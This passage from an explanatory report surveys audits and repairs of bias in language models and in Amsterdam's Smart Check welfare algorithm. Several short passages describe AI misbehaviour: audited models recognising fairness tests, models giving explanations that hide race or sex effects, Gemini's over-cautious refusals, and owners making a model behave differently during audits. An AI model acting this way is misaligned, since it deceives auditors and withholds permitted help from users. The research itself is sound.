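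For yes-or-no recommendations, only the pairs with different answers reveal a gap. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs in the US. The prompt told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, said yes to only the white candidate in 953 pairs and to only the black candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of the total, slightly more than the gap of 1.6 percentage points that an earlier experiment found among human recruiters at large US companies. To check for chance, the researchers used McNemar's test:

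$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|953-443|-1)^2}{953+443} \approx 186$$

Here *b* and *c* are the two counts, and the result is far above 3.84, this test's usual cut-off for statistical significance.

A model can change many decisions and still show a small net gap. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of them. Its net gap of 3 points in favor of black candidates implies that about 2,180 of these pairs favored the black candidate and 1,460 went the other way. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) argues that such changes are harmful even when they balance out and a disparate-impact test finds nothing, because an applicant can lose an interview over a name. Gao and colleagues ran each candidate only once, at the setting meant to remove randomness, so some of the changes may still be noise. An auditor should report the net gap and the share of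 decisions that changed, along with the share that changes when the name stays the same.

### What audits of recent models found

None of the 13 newer models that Gao and colleagues tested significantly favored white candidates. Nine favored black candidates, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four had no clear gap. In the table, a positive number means the model favored white or male candidates.

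| Model | White minus black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 points | +1.92 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The researchers suggest that developers' later training first reversed the old bias and then moved models towards neutrality. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and their evidence of the old bias comes from a single model.

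Other recent audits differ on the direction of the bias. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in 12 versions that combined two sexes with six ethnic groups. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average. However, the versions also differed in wording, with adjectives such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers gave both sexes the same wording for 300 CVs, male names, titles and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four prompted to act as a senior expert. Where that effect was clear, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. A model could favor women for interviews and still suggest paying them less, so an employer should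 audit every output it uses.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models that were current in mid-2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated, approved or ranked invented people in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the gap between black and white applicants in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 points, and the data were consistent with a gap of at most about half a point in either direction. This is good evidence that names alone have little effect on these five models with short, simple prompts, but it is based on only 12 underlying CVs and does not cover clues other than names.

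The same study found that audits can mislead in several ways. The models always declared a tie when they ranked four identical applications under different names, or applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. When asked what such a request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, so a tie in an obvious test reveals very little. Vohra and Ravikiran also disguised the test by giving the candidates different qualifications and rotating the names among them across many requests. The models then never declared a tie and rarely recognized the purpose, and the rankings still showed no clear racial gap. But candidates listed first gained 0.11 places, an effect about as large as any demographic one in the study, so an employer that uses a model to rank CVs should shuffle their order.

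Vohra and Ravikiran found that rewording the instructions seemed to lower black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points, but then noticed that the two groups had been matched with different applications. On applications shared by both groups, the effect was 0.01 points. They also tested their method by planting disparities of known size. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. Any institution should run this kind of check before reporting "no bias found".

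Another obstacle is the time audits take. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) notes that building dozens of matched CVs for each type of job, and doing it again whenever the model changes, is too slow to keep up with companies' software updates. It proposes having language models write the CVs. This makes frequent audits practical, but the writing model may have its own biases, so people should check a sample.

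### Why anti-bias prompts fail

The easiest repair for a customer is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. With simple prompts, the instructions brought gaps between groups close to zero.

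The researchers then kept the anti-bias instructions but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking those three commercial systems to reason before answering removed the gap, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Every gap favored black candidates over white ones and women over men. Meta's description praised diversity, but deleting that language made little difference.

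Reading the models' explanations did not help either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex. None of the explanations mentioned race or sex, so a recruiter who checked whether each one sounded reasonable would not have noticed the bias.

Given these results, an employer's test of its own prompt may not hold after someone rewrites the job advert. An employer that assumes bias always runs against minorities might also add an instruction that widens the gap. Employers should audit the full production prompt and repeat the audit whenever that prompt changes.

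### Editing the model from the inside

Karvonen and Marks had more success with a repair that needs access to the weights. As a language model reads a CV, it represents each word as a long list of numbers. The researchers fed open-weight models many texts about people of different races and sexes and averaged the numbers for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gives a direction, *u*, that roughly tracks race or sex. While the model reads a new CV, the edit replaces each list of numbers *v* with

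$$v' = v - \big(\langle v, u\rangle - m\big)\,u$$

where ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far *v* lies along the direction, and *m* is the midpoint between the two groups. Suppose texts about white people average 3 on this scale and texts about black people average −1. The midpoint is 1, so the edit moves a CV at 2.6 to 1 and leaves everything unrelated to the direction as it was.

The edit usually cut gaps in interview rates to below 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5, even with the details that had made the prompts fail. The researchers had found the directions using texts that stated or clearly signalled race, but the edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, which removing names would not have hidden.

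The repair lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. The study covered only black and white candidates and men and women, and most of its prompts had no detailed job description. Still, for an employer that runs an open-weight model itself, this is probably the most promising repair to try first.

### Fine-tuning on pairs, demonstrations and preferences

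Fine-tuning changes the weights permanently, using a much smaller dataset than the original corpus. The data come in three main forms.

| Data | Example for a hiring assistant | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pairs | The same CV under two names, both with a score of 7 | To give both versions the same answer |
| Written demonstrations | A question about a candidate and a good answer by a person | To produce answers like the one shown |
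| Preference pairs | A question with a better answer and a worse one | To make the better answer more likely than the worse one |

The first two work like ordinary training, since the model adjusts its weights to make the given answer more probable. Preference training needs a further step to turn a comparison into an update. In the original approach, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people prefer, and then train the language model to score well with it. A simpler method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), skips the reward model. For each pair of answers, it minimizes

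$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})} - \log\frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives a particular answer, and π_ref is the same probability for a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the original.

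Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, used DPO to reduce gender bias. In one example, parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the question is who is a good preschool teacher. The text doesn't contain the answer, so the chosen response is "Not answerable" and the rejected one is "The female teacher". Suppose the original model gives these responses probabilities of 20% and 60%. At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which raises the first probability relative to the second. If the probabilities reach 40% and 30%, the bracket equals 1.39. With β at 0.1, as in the study, σ rises to 0.535 and the loss falls to 0.63. As the bracket grows, each further update from this pair becomes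 smaller.

The researchers made 7,694 such pairs from 3,847 questions about gender in BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous, like the one about the teachers, and the other half include facts that settle the answer. The researchers trained three small models on the pairs in a single pass, then tested them on gender and other characteristics. Average accuracy rose by 14.5% for Mistral 7B, 7.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and accuracy improved for every characteristic.

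Despite the overall gains, all three models became significantly less accurate on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, and Llama also got worse on ambiguous questions about disability and sexual orientation. One possible reason is that many of the training pairs rewarded a definite answer, which may have made the models more likely to name somebody. Consistent with this, the gains were much larger on settled questions than on ambiguous ones. Part of Mistral's improvement was unrelated to fairness, since the original model often failed to answer in the required format and training corrected that. Because the training and test questions came from the same benchmark, the study is weak evidence of how the models would treat a real applicant.

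Other methods also seem to commonly cause harm on characteristics they do not target. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, ran 160 repairs on ten models, each targeting bias about race, religion, gender or profession. The repairs used prompts, edits to internal calculations and small changes to the weights. The models were scored on both even-handedness and basic coherence, so a model could not score well by producing equally incoherent text about every group. Only 20.6% of the repairs significantly improved the score for their target, while 31.5% of the checks on other characteristics found significant harm. These figures do not cover fine-tuning on new examples, and the models were small.

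Side effects can also be helpful. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) describes repairs for gender and race that also shifted scores on nationality, religion and other characteristics, mostly for the better. But TinyBERT, one of its three models, overshot, going from 58.2 to 46.2 on a scale where 50 means no preference for stereotypes and lower scores mean a preference for their opposites. Since nobody can yet predict which way a side effect will go, the developer has to test every characteristic after each round of training and report the results for ambiguous and settled questions separately.

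### Dialect prejudice beneath polite answers

A model can learn to describe a group favorably without treating its members any better. The best-known evidence is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 12 models short texts in African American English or Standardized American English, such as tweets that contained "they be feelin too real" or "they feel too real". Without mentioning race in the prompts, they measured which adjectives, jobs and verdicts each model associated with the writer.

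One study compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was, to see what that training had changed. When prompts explicitly named African Americans, the average favorability of the adjectives the models chose rose from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. When prompts instead used African American English, it rose only from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not a significant change. OpenAI probably changed other things between the two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. It does show that a model can improve a lot on explicit questions about race while its dialect prejudice stays almost the same.

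The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text the defendant had written, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of the standard dialect 62.1%. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the models learned to avoid open racism from developers' datasets, but that those datasets contained no examples that would teach them to treat the dialects equally.

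Later work supports parts of this explanation. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites findings that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, and that reward models tend to give lower scores to text written in it. If so, preference training can teach the prejudice it is supposed to remove.

Results on open bias are less consistent. *Aligning to What?* (2025) applied the same kind of test to models with preference training and found negative associations even when the prompt named African Americans. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) had models assign the words "black" and "white" to pleasant and unpleasant ideas. The original model linked "black" to the unpleasant ones 64.1% of the time. After safety training, the figure rose to 91.4%, although the model had become better at rejecting openly racist statements. The researchers suggest that the trained model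 interpreted the words as colors, so its safeguards against racial bias were not triggered. When the prompts included names that signalled race, the figure was 38.5%. Some of the 91.4% may therefore reflect an ordinary association between darkness and bad things, which is less worrying than prejudice against people.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on 2,019 tweets in African American English and versions of them in the standard dialect. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They generally rated the African American English versions worse, and the gap usually widened when they rated both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average gap grew by about half. The reassuring results for names in side-by-side rankings therefore do not carry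 over to dialect. Shortlisting also compares applicants side by side, so a test that scores one applicant at a time could understate the bias.

The researchers then tried to repair Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning it on about 1,600 of the pairs. The target score for both tweets in a pair was the one the original model had given the standard version. When the retrained model rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for about half the traits, though the paper is inconsistent about which ones. When it compared tweets side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Each training example contained only one tweet, which may be why the repair did not carry over to comparisons. A developer whose product ranks people should include comparisons in the training data.

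### Over-correction and Google's Gemini pause

A repair can also teach a model to ignore facts. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, the right answer is always a version of "unknown". A model that gave this answer to everything would get all of those questions right and all the questions whose context supplies an answer wrong. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) finds a milder version of this problem in models given anti-bias prompts, which do better on ambiguous questions but become worse at using the evidence they are given. The trade-off is avoidable. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on written demonstrations scored 97% on both kinds of question, even though fairness was not the purpose of the training.

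Google's Gemini image generator is a well-known case of over-correction. In February 2024, users found that it produced black and Asian people when asked for German soldiers of 1943, and similarly varied groups when asked for America's founding fathers. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. On February 22, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, then the head of Google's search business, explained in a blog post that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and that the model had become far more cautious than intended.

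The aim behind that tuning was reasonable. DALL-E 2 had shown how readily an image generator defaults to white men, and Google has users worldwide. The mistake was to apply the same correction to every prompt. It suited prompts like "a doctor", which leave the person's race and sex open, but not prompts like "a German soldier in 1943", which largely settle both. Testing both kinds of prompt would probably have exposed the fault before launch.

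Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that month that he hoped to restore the feature within a couple of weeks, but it took about six months. In late August 2024 Google began to offer images of people again, at first to paying customers who wrote in English, using a new model called Imagen 3. The company cited technical improvements, better test sets and more attempts to provoke failures. It continued to block realistic pictures of identifiable people and any pictures of children. Google did not publish enough detail to show whether the improvements came from retraining, filters or changes to users' prompts.

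Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of error in text, in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. They wrote roughly 16,000 questions to test whether models distinguish between groups when they should. For example, the US military draft applies only to men, so a model that treats the sexes identically gives a wrong answer. Across ten models, they found that this ability is separate from what the usual bias tests measure, and that common ways of reducing bias can weaken it.

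### What should count as bias

These cases reflect a disagreement about the goal. On one view, a model is biased if changing only a person's race or sex changes its answer. Gao and colleagues take this position on hiring and regard a preference for black applicants as no more acceptable than a preference for white ones. They argue that each applicant deserves to be judged on his or her own record. The standard is also easy to test, because the auditor doesn't have to decide what each group is owed.

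Wang and colleagues argue that ignoring group differences is mathematically convenient but often a poor moral rule. Laws, diseases and insults affect groups differently, and a model that doesn't account for this can mislead or hurt people. They separate questions of fact, such as who is subject to the draft, from questions of value, such as whether an insult does more harm to one group than to another. Developers can correct factual errors with better evidence, but people with different values will keep disagreeing about questions of value, so a developer has to choose an answer and should be open about having chosen.

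In the hiring audits, a preference for groups that face discrimination elsewhere appeared without anyone choosing it. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, it appeared or disappeared depending on details such as the company's name. Some people defend a modest preference of this kind, but even they have little reason to want one that is unintended and inconsistent.

Images raise a different problem, because a request for "a nurse" has no correct answer. A developer could match the share of men among nurses today, show men and women equally often, or ask the user. Matching today's share is accurate but repeats the imbalance in millions of new pictures, while showing men and women equally often misrepresents the profession.

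Much of the dispute is easier to handle if the institution asks whether the characteristic is relevant to the particular question. A name has no bearing on whether someone can do a job, so two CVs that differ only in the name should get the same score. But a patient's sex can matter a great deal to a diagnosis. Fairness-aligned data for a language model should therefore include pairs in which the answer must stay the same and pairs in which it must change. If the data includes only the first kind, training rewards the model for ignoring the characteristic even where it is relevant.

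## Testing the retrained model and returning it to use

A developer usually compares several retrained versions of a model and keeps the one with the best results. Some of that version's apparent success is luck, as with the best of the 50 screeners. It therefore needs further tests, each closer to real use than the one before.

| Stage | What the institution does | Problems that earlier stages would miss |
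|---|---|---|
| Fresh test set | Scores past cases that nobody used in the repair | The repair worked only on the cases used to choose it |
| Silent run | Scores live cases, while staff decide without seeing the scores | Today's applicants differ from past ones, or the threshold flags far too many of them |
| Limited pilot | Lets staff act on the scores in a small share of cases | Staff trust the scores too much, or check them less carefully for some groups |
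| Monitored use | Uses the model everywhere and keeps testing it | The applicants, the staff or the model change |

The institution should set its measure, margin and pass marks before retraining begins. The test set should represent the people the model will score, even if the training data no longer do. *The Fairness Handbook* (openresearch.amsterdam, 2022), which Amsterdam's city government wrote for its developers, allows them to over- or undersample groups in the training data but tells them to leave the validation and test data unchanged. It also tells them to return to an earlier phase if they find bias. The next version of the model then needs new test cases.

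The tests should cover every protected group that the institution can measure, since a repair for one group can harm another. In the pilot, the institution should assign cases at random to either the model or the existing process. Both then handle similar applicants over the same months, so a difference in results is unlikely to come from a change in who applied.

### How many cases a test needs

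Suppose an agency wants to know whether a fraud model wrongly flags 15% of innocent people in one group and 10% in another. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap. The number of people it needs in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

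Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two false positive rates, 1.96 is the usual cut-off for significance, and 0.84 is the value that gives 80% power. The result is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or 682. A slightly more exact formula gives 686, so about 690 per group is a sensible target.

Only people the model should not flag count toward the sample, because the false positive rate is calculated from them alone. If 93% of applicants are innocent, the agency needs about 740 applicants per group. If one group makes up only 5% of applicants, finding that many of its members will take nearly 15,000 applications. Smaller gaps require much larger samples. Distinguishing a false positive rate of 10% from one of 12.5% takes about 2,500 innocent people per group.

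A test that finds no significant gap does not necessarily show that the gap is small. With 690 people per group and a false positive rate of 10% in both, the margin of error on the gap is about 3.2 percentage points. If the agency's limit is five points, it should accept the model only if the measured gap is below about 1.8 points, so that the whole range of plausible values is within the limit.

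### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took more care with a welfare model called Smart Check than most institutions do, but still abandoned it. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw describe the project in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). When someone applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to replace the caseworker's initial check. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those cases, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

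Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses, and flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. The city chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to individual features. It also left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

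The labels came from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that staff had used subjective judgment to assign the labels. More than 50% of the training cases had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The model had therefore learned from people who were already under suspicion, but it would have to score every applicant.

The city also asked for advice from its Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council objected to features such as year of birth, and the developers removed potentially discriminatory features. The council still wanted the project stopped. In March 2022 it argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

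### What the first test found

The city next tested the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Lighthouse Reports published the first model's results by citizenship.

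| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged ÷ all who did not warrant investigation) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate (wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged) | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants) | 17.68% | 13.70% |

An innocent non-Dutch applicant was much more likely to face an investigation than an innocent Dutch one, but the model's flags were right more often for non-Dutch applicants. As with COMPAS, the base rates differed. Dividing each group's false positive share by its false positive rate shows that 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch applicants did not warrant investigation. The base rates were therefore about 60% and 47%, so the people in these data were not typical of everyone who applies for welfare.

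The city chose to equalize the false positive share so that the burden of wrongful investigations would fall evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency, and that rate is indeed a poor guide to harm here. But the false positive share also has a drawback. It equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that is innocent, so a group with a smaller proportion of innocent people can have a low share even if the model wrongly flags many of them. Non-Dutch applicants were 29% worse off than Dutch ones by the city's measure, but 70% worse off by the false positive rate. The false positive rate seems the better target for a system that can send investigators to someone's home.

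The city also tested its caseworkers, who had the opposite bias. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### The repair and the pilot

The developers then reweighted the training data by nationality. Among investigation-worthy cases, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. Both groups then had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

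However, the repair substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It also increased the disadvantage of full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city hadn't noticed this because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned of a similar problem, arguing that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

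Before the pilot, the city said in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on "almost all sensitive characteristics". It also promised that one employee would decide whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications during the 2023 pilot, and its bias reversed. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Investigations rose, but the share that found a problem was almost the same as the caseworkers'.

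The city's research platform gives a more favorable account, in which the final evaluation found fewer false positives than under the old method and was inconclusive on bias. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because more investigations with the same success rate should produce more false positives. They may use different baselines. Lighthouse Reports adds that the model fully replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no comparison. The joint article, however, describes a person reviewing the same applications. Leaving a random half of the applications with caseworkers would have provided a comparison.

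Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. The project manager had wanted another 12 months of testing. The city estimated the project's cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The city returned to relying on its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased too. A report it promised on their biases has been delayed several times.

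### Why the bias may have reversed

The threshold probably explains much of the rise in investigations. Suppose the scores were accurate probabilities for people like those in the training data, half of whom were investigation-worthy. A score of 0.56 then corresponds to odds of 0.56 ÷ 0.44, or 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of live applicants are investigation-worthy, the starting odds are 0.075 to 1 instead of 1 to 1. The odds at the threshold fall to about 0.096 to 1, so the model would flag people with as little as a 9% chance of a real problem. To flag only those with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. This calculation is rough because the 7% counts people whom caseworkers flagged, rather than people with real errors. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low, but points out that this doesn't readily explain why the bias changed direction.

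The repair may have overcorrected. The weights offset a link between nationality and the label in the old investigations. If that link was weaker among ordinary applicants, the same weights would push the model too far the other way. This could explain the reversal for nationality, but the gender gap also reversed, and the city had not tried to correct it. Reweighting by nationality could have affected the gender gap only indirectly.

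The applicants may also have changed. More than a year passed between the last applications in the first test and the pilot, and the city seems to have started the pilot without another silent run of the reweighted model on recent cases. Such a run would have shown how many people the model would flag. Scoring the pilot applications with the original model as well could help tell the two explanations apart. If the original model also wrongly flagged more women and Dutch applicants, the reweighting was probably not the main cause.

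The difference may well be due to chance, too. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the women's rate would be 22% higher, but *z* would be only 1.4, which is not statistically significant. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men and 24.4% of the women, *z* would be 2.1, which is just significant. Whether a 22% difference is significant therefore depends on how often the model wrongly flagged applicants. The evidence is weaker for smaller groups. If a fifth of the 1,600 applicants belonged to a minority, a test would detect the gap between 10% and 15% in the earlier example only about 60% to 70% of the time.

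Finally, staff decided which flags counted as wrong. If investigators were quicker to clear women and Dutch applicants, any screening method would seem to flag those groups wrongly more often. This would fit with the caseworkers and the pilot showing bias in the same direction. It fits less well with the first test, in which experts also judged the flags but the pattern was the opposite. Relabelling a sample of the files blind would have helped to check this.

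The evidence does not point to any one of these causes. It suggests that the city was right not to fully deploy the model, and that the pilot was too small and its comparison too weak to show whether reweighting had failed.

### Improving one measure need not worsen another

The impossibility theorems rule out closing every fairness gap completely, but not shrinking several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports makes a common mistake about them when it describes the wider gap in false discovery rates as mathematically guaranteed and says that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

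Amsterdam's figures can illustrate this. Out of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants in the data, the first model flagged about 354 correctly and 177 wrongly. Out of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, it flagged 209 correctly and 137 wrongly. Out of the same numbers of applicants, a hypothetical better model flags 354 non-Dutch applicants correctly and 120 wrongly, and 259 Dutch applicants correctly and 107 wrongly.

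| Measure | First model (non-Dutch, Dutch) | Gap | Imagined model (non-Dutch, Dutch) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0%, 34.6% | 18.5 points | 47.4%, 36.6% | 10.8 points |
| False positive rate | 43.9%, 25.9% | 18.0 points | 29.8%, 20.2% | 9.6 points |
| False discovery rate | 33.3%, 39.6% | 6.3 points | 25.3%, 29.2% | 3.9 points |

All three gaps shrink even though the base rates are unchanged, and fewer innocent people in each group face an investigation. These improvements come from the imagined model's greater accuracy, which in practice would probably require better labels or features.

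Some progress is possible without retraining. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) developed a method that adjusts a trained model's outputs to keep the gaps in selection rates, error rates and predictive values small at the same time. In their experiments, it simultaneously improved fairness on these measures with little loss of performance.

An institution can also estimate what is achievable before it starts a repair. Bell and colleagues derive a formula that uses the groups' base rates and the margins the institution will tolerate to calculate which combinations of error rates and accuracy are possible. The base rates in Amsterdam's figures differ by about 13 points, which is within the range where the researchers found many models that met three error measures to within five points. The city would have needed to repeat the calculation with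 base rates for ordinary applicants, but it had no mathematical reason to expect every repair to make something else worse.

### Audit samples that make a model look fair

Amsterdam published its model's failures, but an owner eager to return its repaired model to use may be tempted to hide any that remain. If the owner selects the cases for the audit, it can choose or alter records so that the model appears to treat groups equally. It could also make the model behave differently during the audit, much as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

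*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) studies how well a regulator could detect manipulated samples. In its set-up, the owner gives the auditor part of its data, and a regulator with access to all the data checks whether that part is representative. The regulator measures how much the sample's mix of groups, features and decisions differs from the full dataset's, then does the same for many random samples of the same size. If the owner's sample differs more from the full dataset than 95% of the random samples do, the regulator has reason to suspect manipulation.

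Suppose the employer with the invented screener submits records for 400 of its 4,000 group B applicants, and the model recommended 40% of those 400 but only 35% of all 4,000. A random sample of 400 would have a rate that high only about once in 70 attempts. A random sample of 800 would have one about once in 2,000 attempts. The researchers' experiments also show the value of larger samples. The table gives the highest impact ratio that a manipulated sample reached without failing any of seven tests.

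| Dataset | True impact ratio | Best undetected result, 10% sample | Best undetected result, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Census income (Adult) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Income (newer census data) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

On the first two datasets, no undetected sample came close to passing the four-fifths rule. On the other two, a model that clearly failed the rule could appear to pass it, even with the larger sample. The income model needed only a modest improvement to pass. In the fraud data, the outcome is so rare that altering a few records can change the ratio substantially.

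Lafargue and colleagues recommend large samples and several different tests, since a sample that passes one may fail another. But more tests also produce more false alarms. If seven independent tests each wrongly reject 5% of honest samples, about 30% of honest samples will fail at least one. The real figure would be lower because the tests overlap, but after a single failure the regulator should still draw its own sample before it accuses anyone of fraud.

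Ideally, the owner never selects the sample. An auditor who can query the model directly could submit past cases and compare its answers with the institution's logged decisions, which would help reveal a model that behaves differently during audits. Ajarra and Basu's querying method works despite false answers only if the owner falsifies each comparison with a probability below 50%.

Privacy law can make independent access difficult. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes a compromise in Amsterdam, where the city could not legally give journalists individual applicants' records. The journalists sent their code and tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. The journalists discovered the disparity affecting parents this way, but they had to trust the city not to return false numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that it did,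 but the city could not reproduce its own split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in its earlier bias report. A regulator that can run the tests itself would not have to trust the owner's numbers. Institutions should also save the exact data, code and random seeds used for every reported result.

### Outcomes for people the model never selects

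Once a model is in use, the institution learns most about the people the model selects. A welfare agency investigates the people its model flags and finds out which flags were wrong, but it seldom learns whether the people who weren't flagged had made serious errors. In Amsterdam's pilot, unflagged applications went to ordinary benefits staff, who could still refer them for investigation. But those staff could infer that the model had not flagged these applications, so they may have checked them less closely.

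The agency can estimate how many cases the model missed by reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 applications, and investigators find that 400 of the flags were right and 600 were wrong. Staff then review 450 of the 9,000 unflagged applications and find serious errors in 18, or 4%. This suggests that the model missed about 360 of the 9,000.

| Measure | Estimate | Plausible range |
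|---|---|---|
| Cases missed | 360 | 200 to 520 |
| False positive rate | 6.5% | 6.4% to 6.6% |
| Share of real cases found | 53% | 43% to 67% |

The uncertainty barely affects the false positive rate, because nearly all the unflagged people are innocent whichever estimate is right. The share of real cases found is much less certain. A fairly small review of each group is therefore enough to check whether the model burdens innocent people unequally, but an agency needs a much larger one to check whether the model overlooks some groups' errors.

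As in the lending simulation, random reviews also make the next training set less one-sided. But they impose on innocent people, so staff should start with the documents they already have and should not visit anyone's home just because that person was sampled.

### Monitoring and repeated audits

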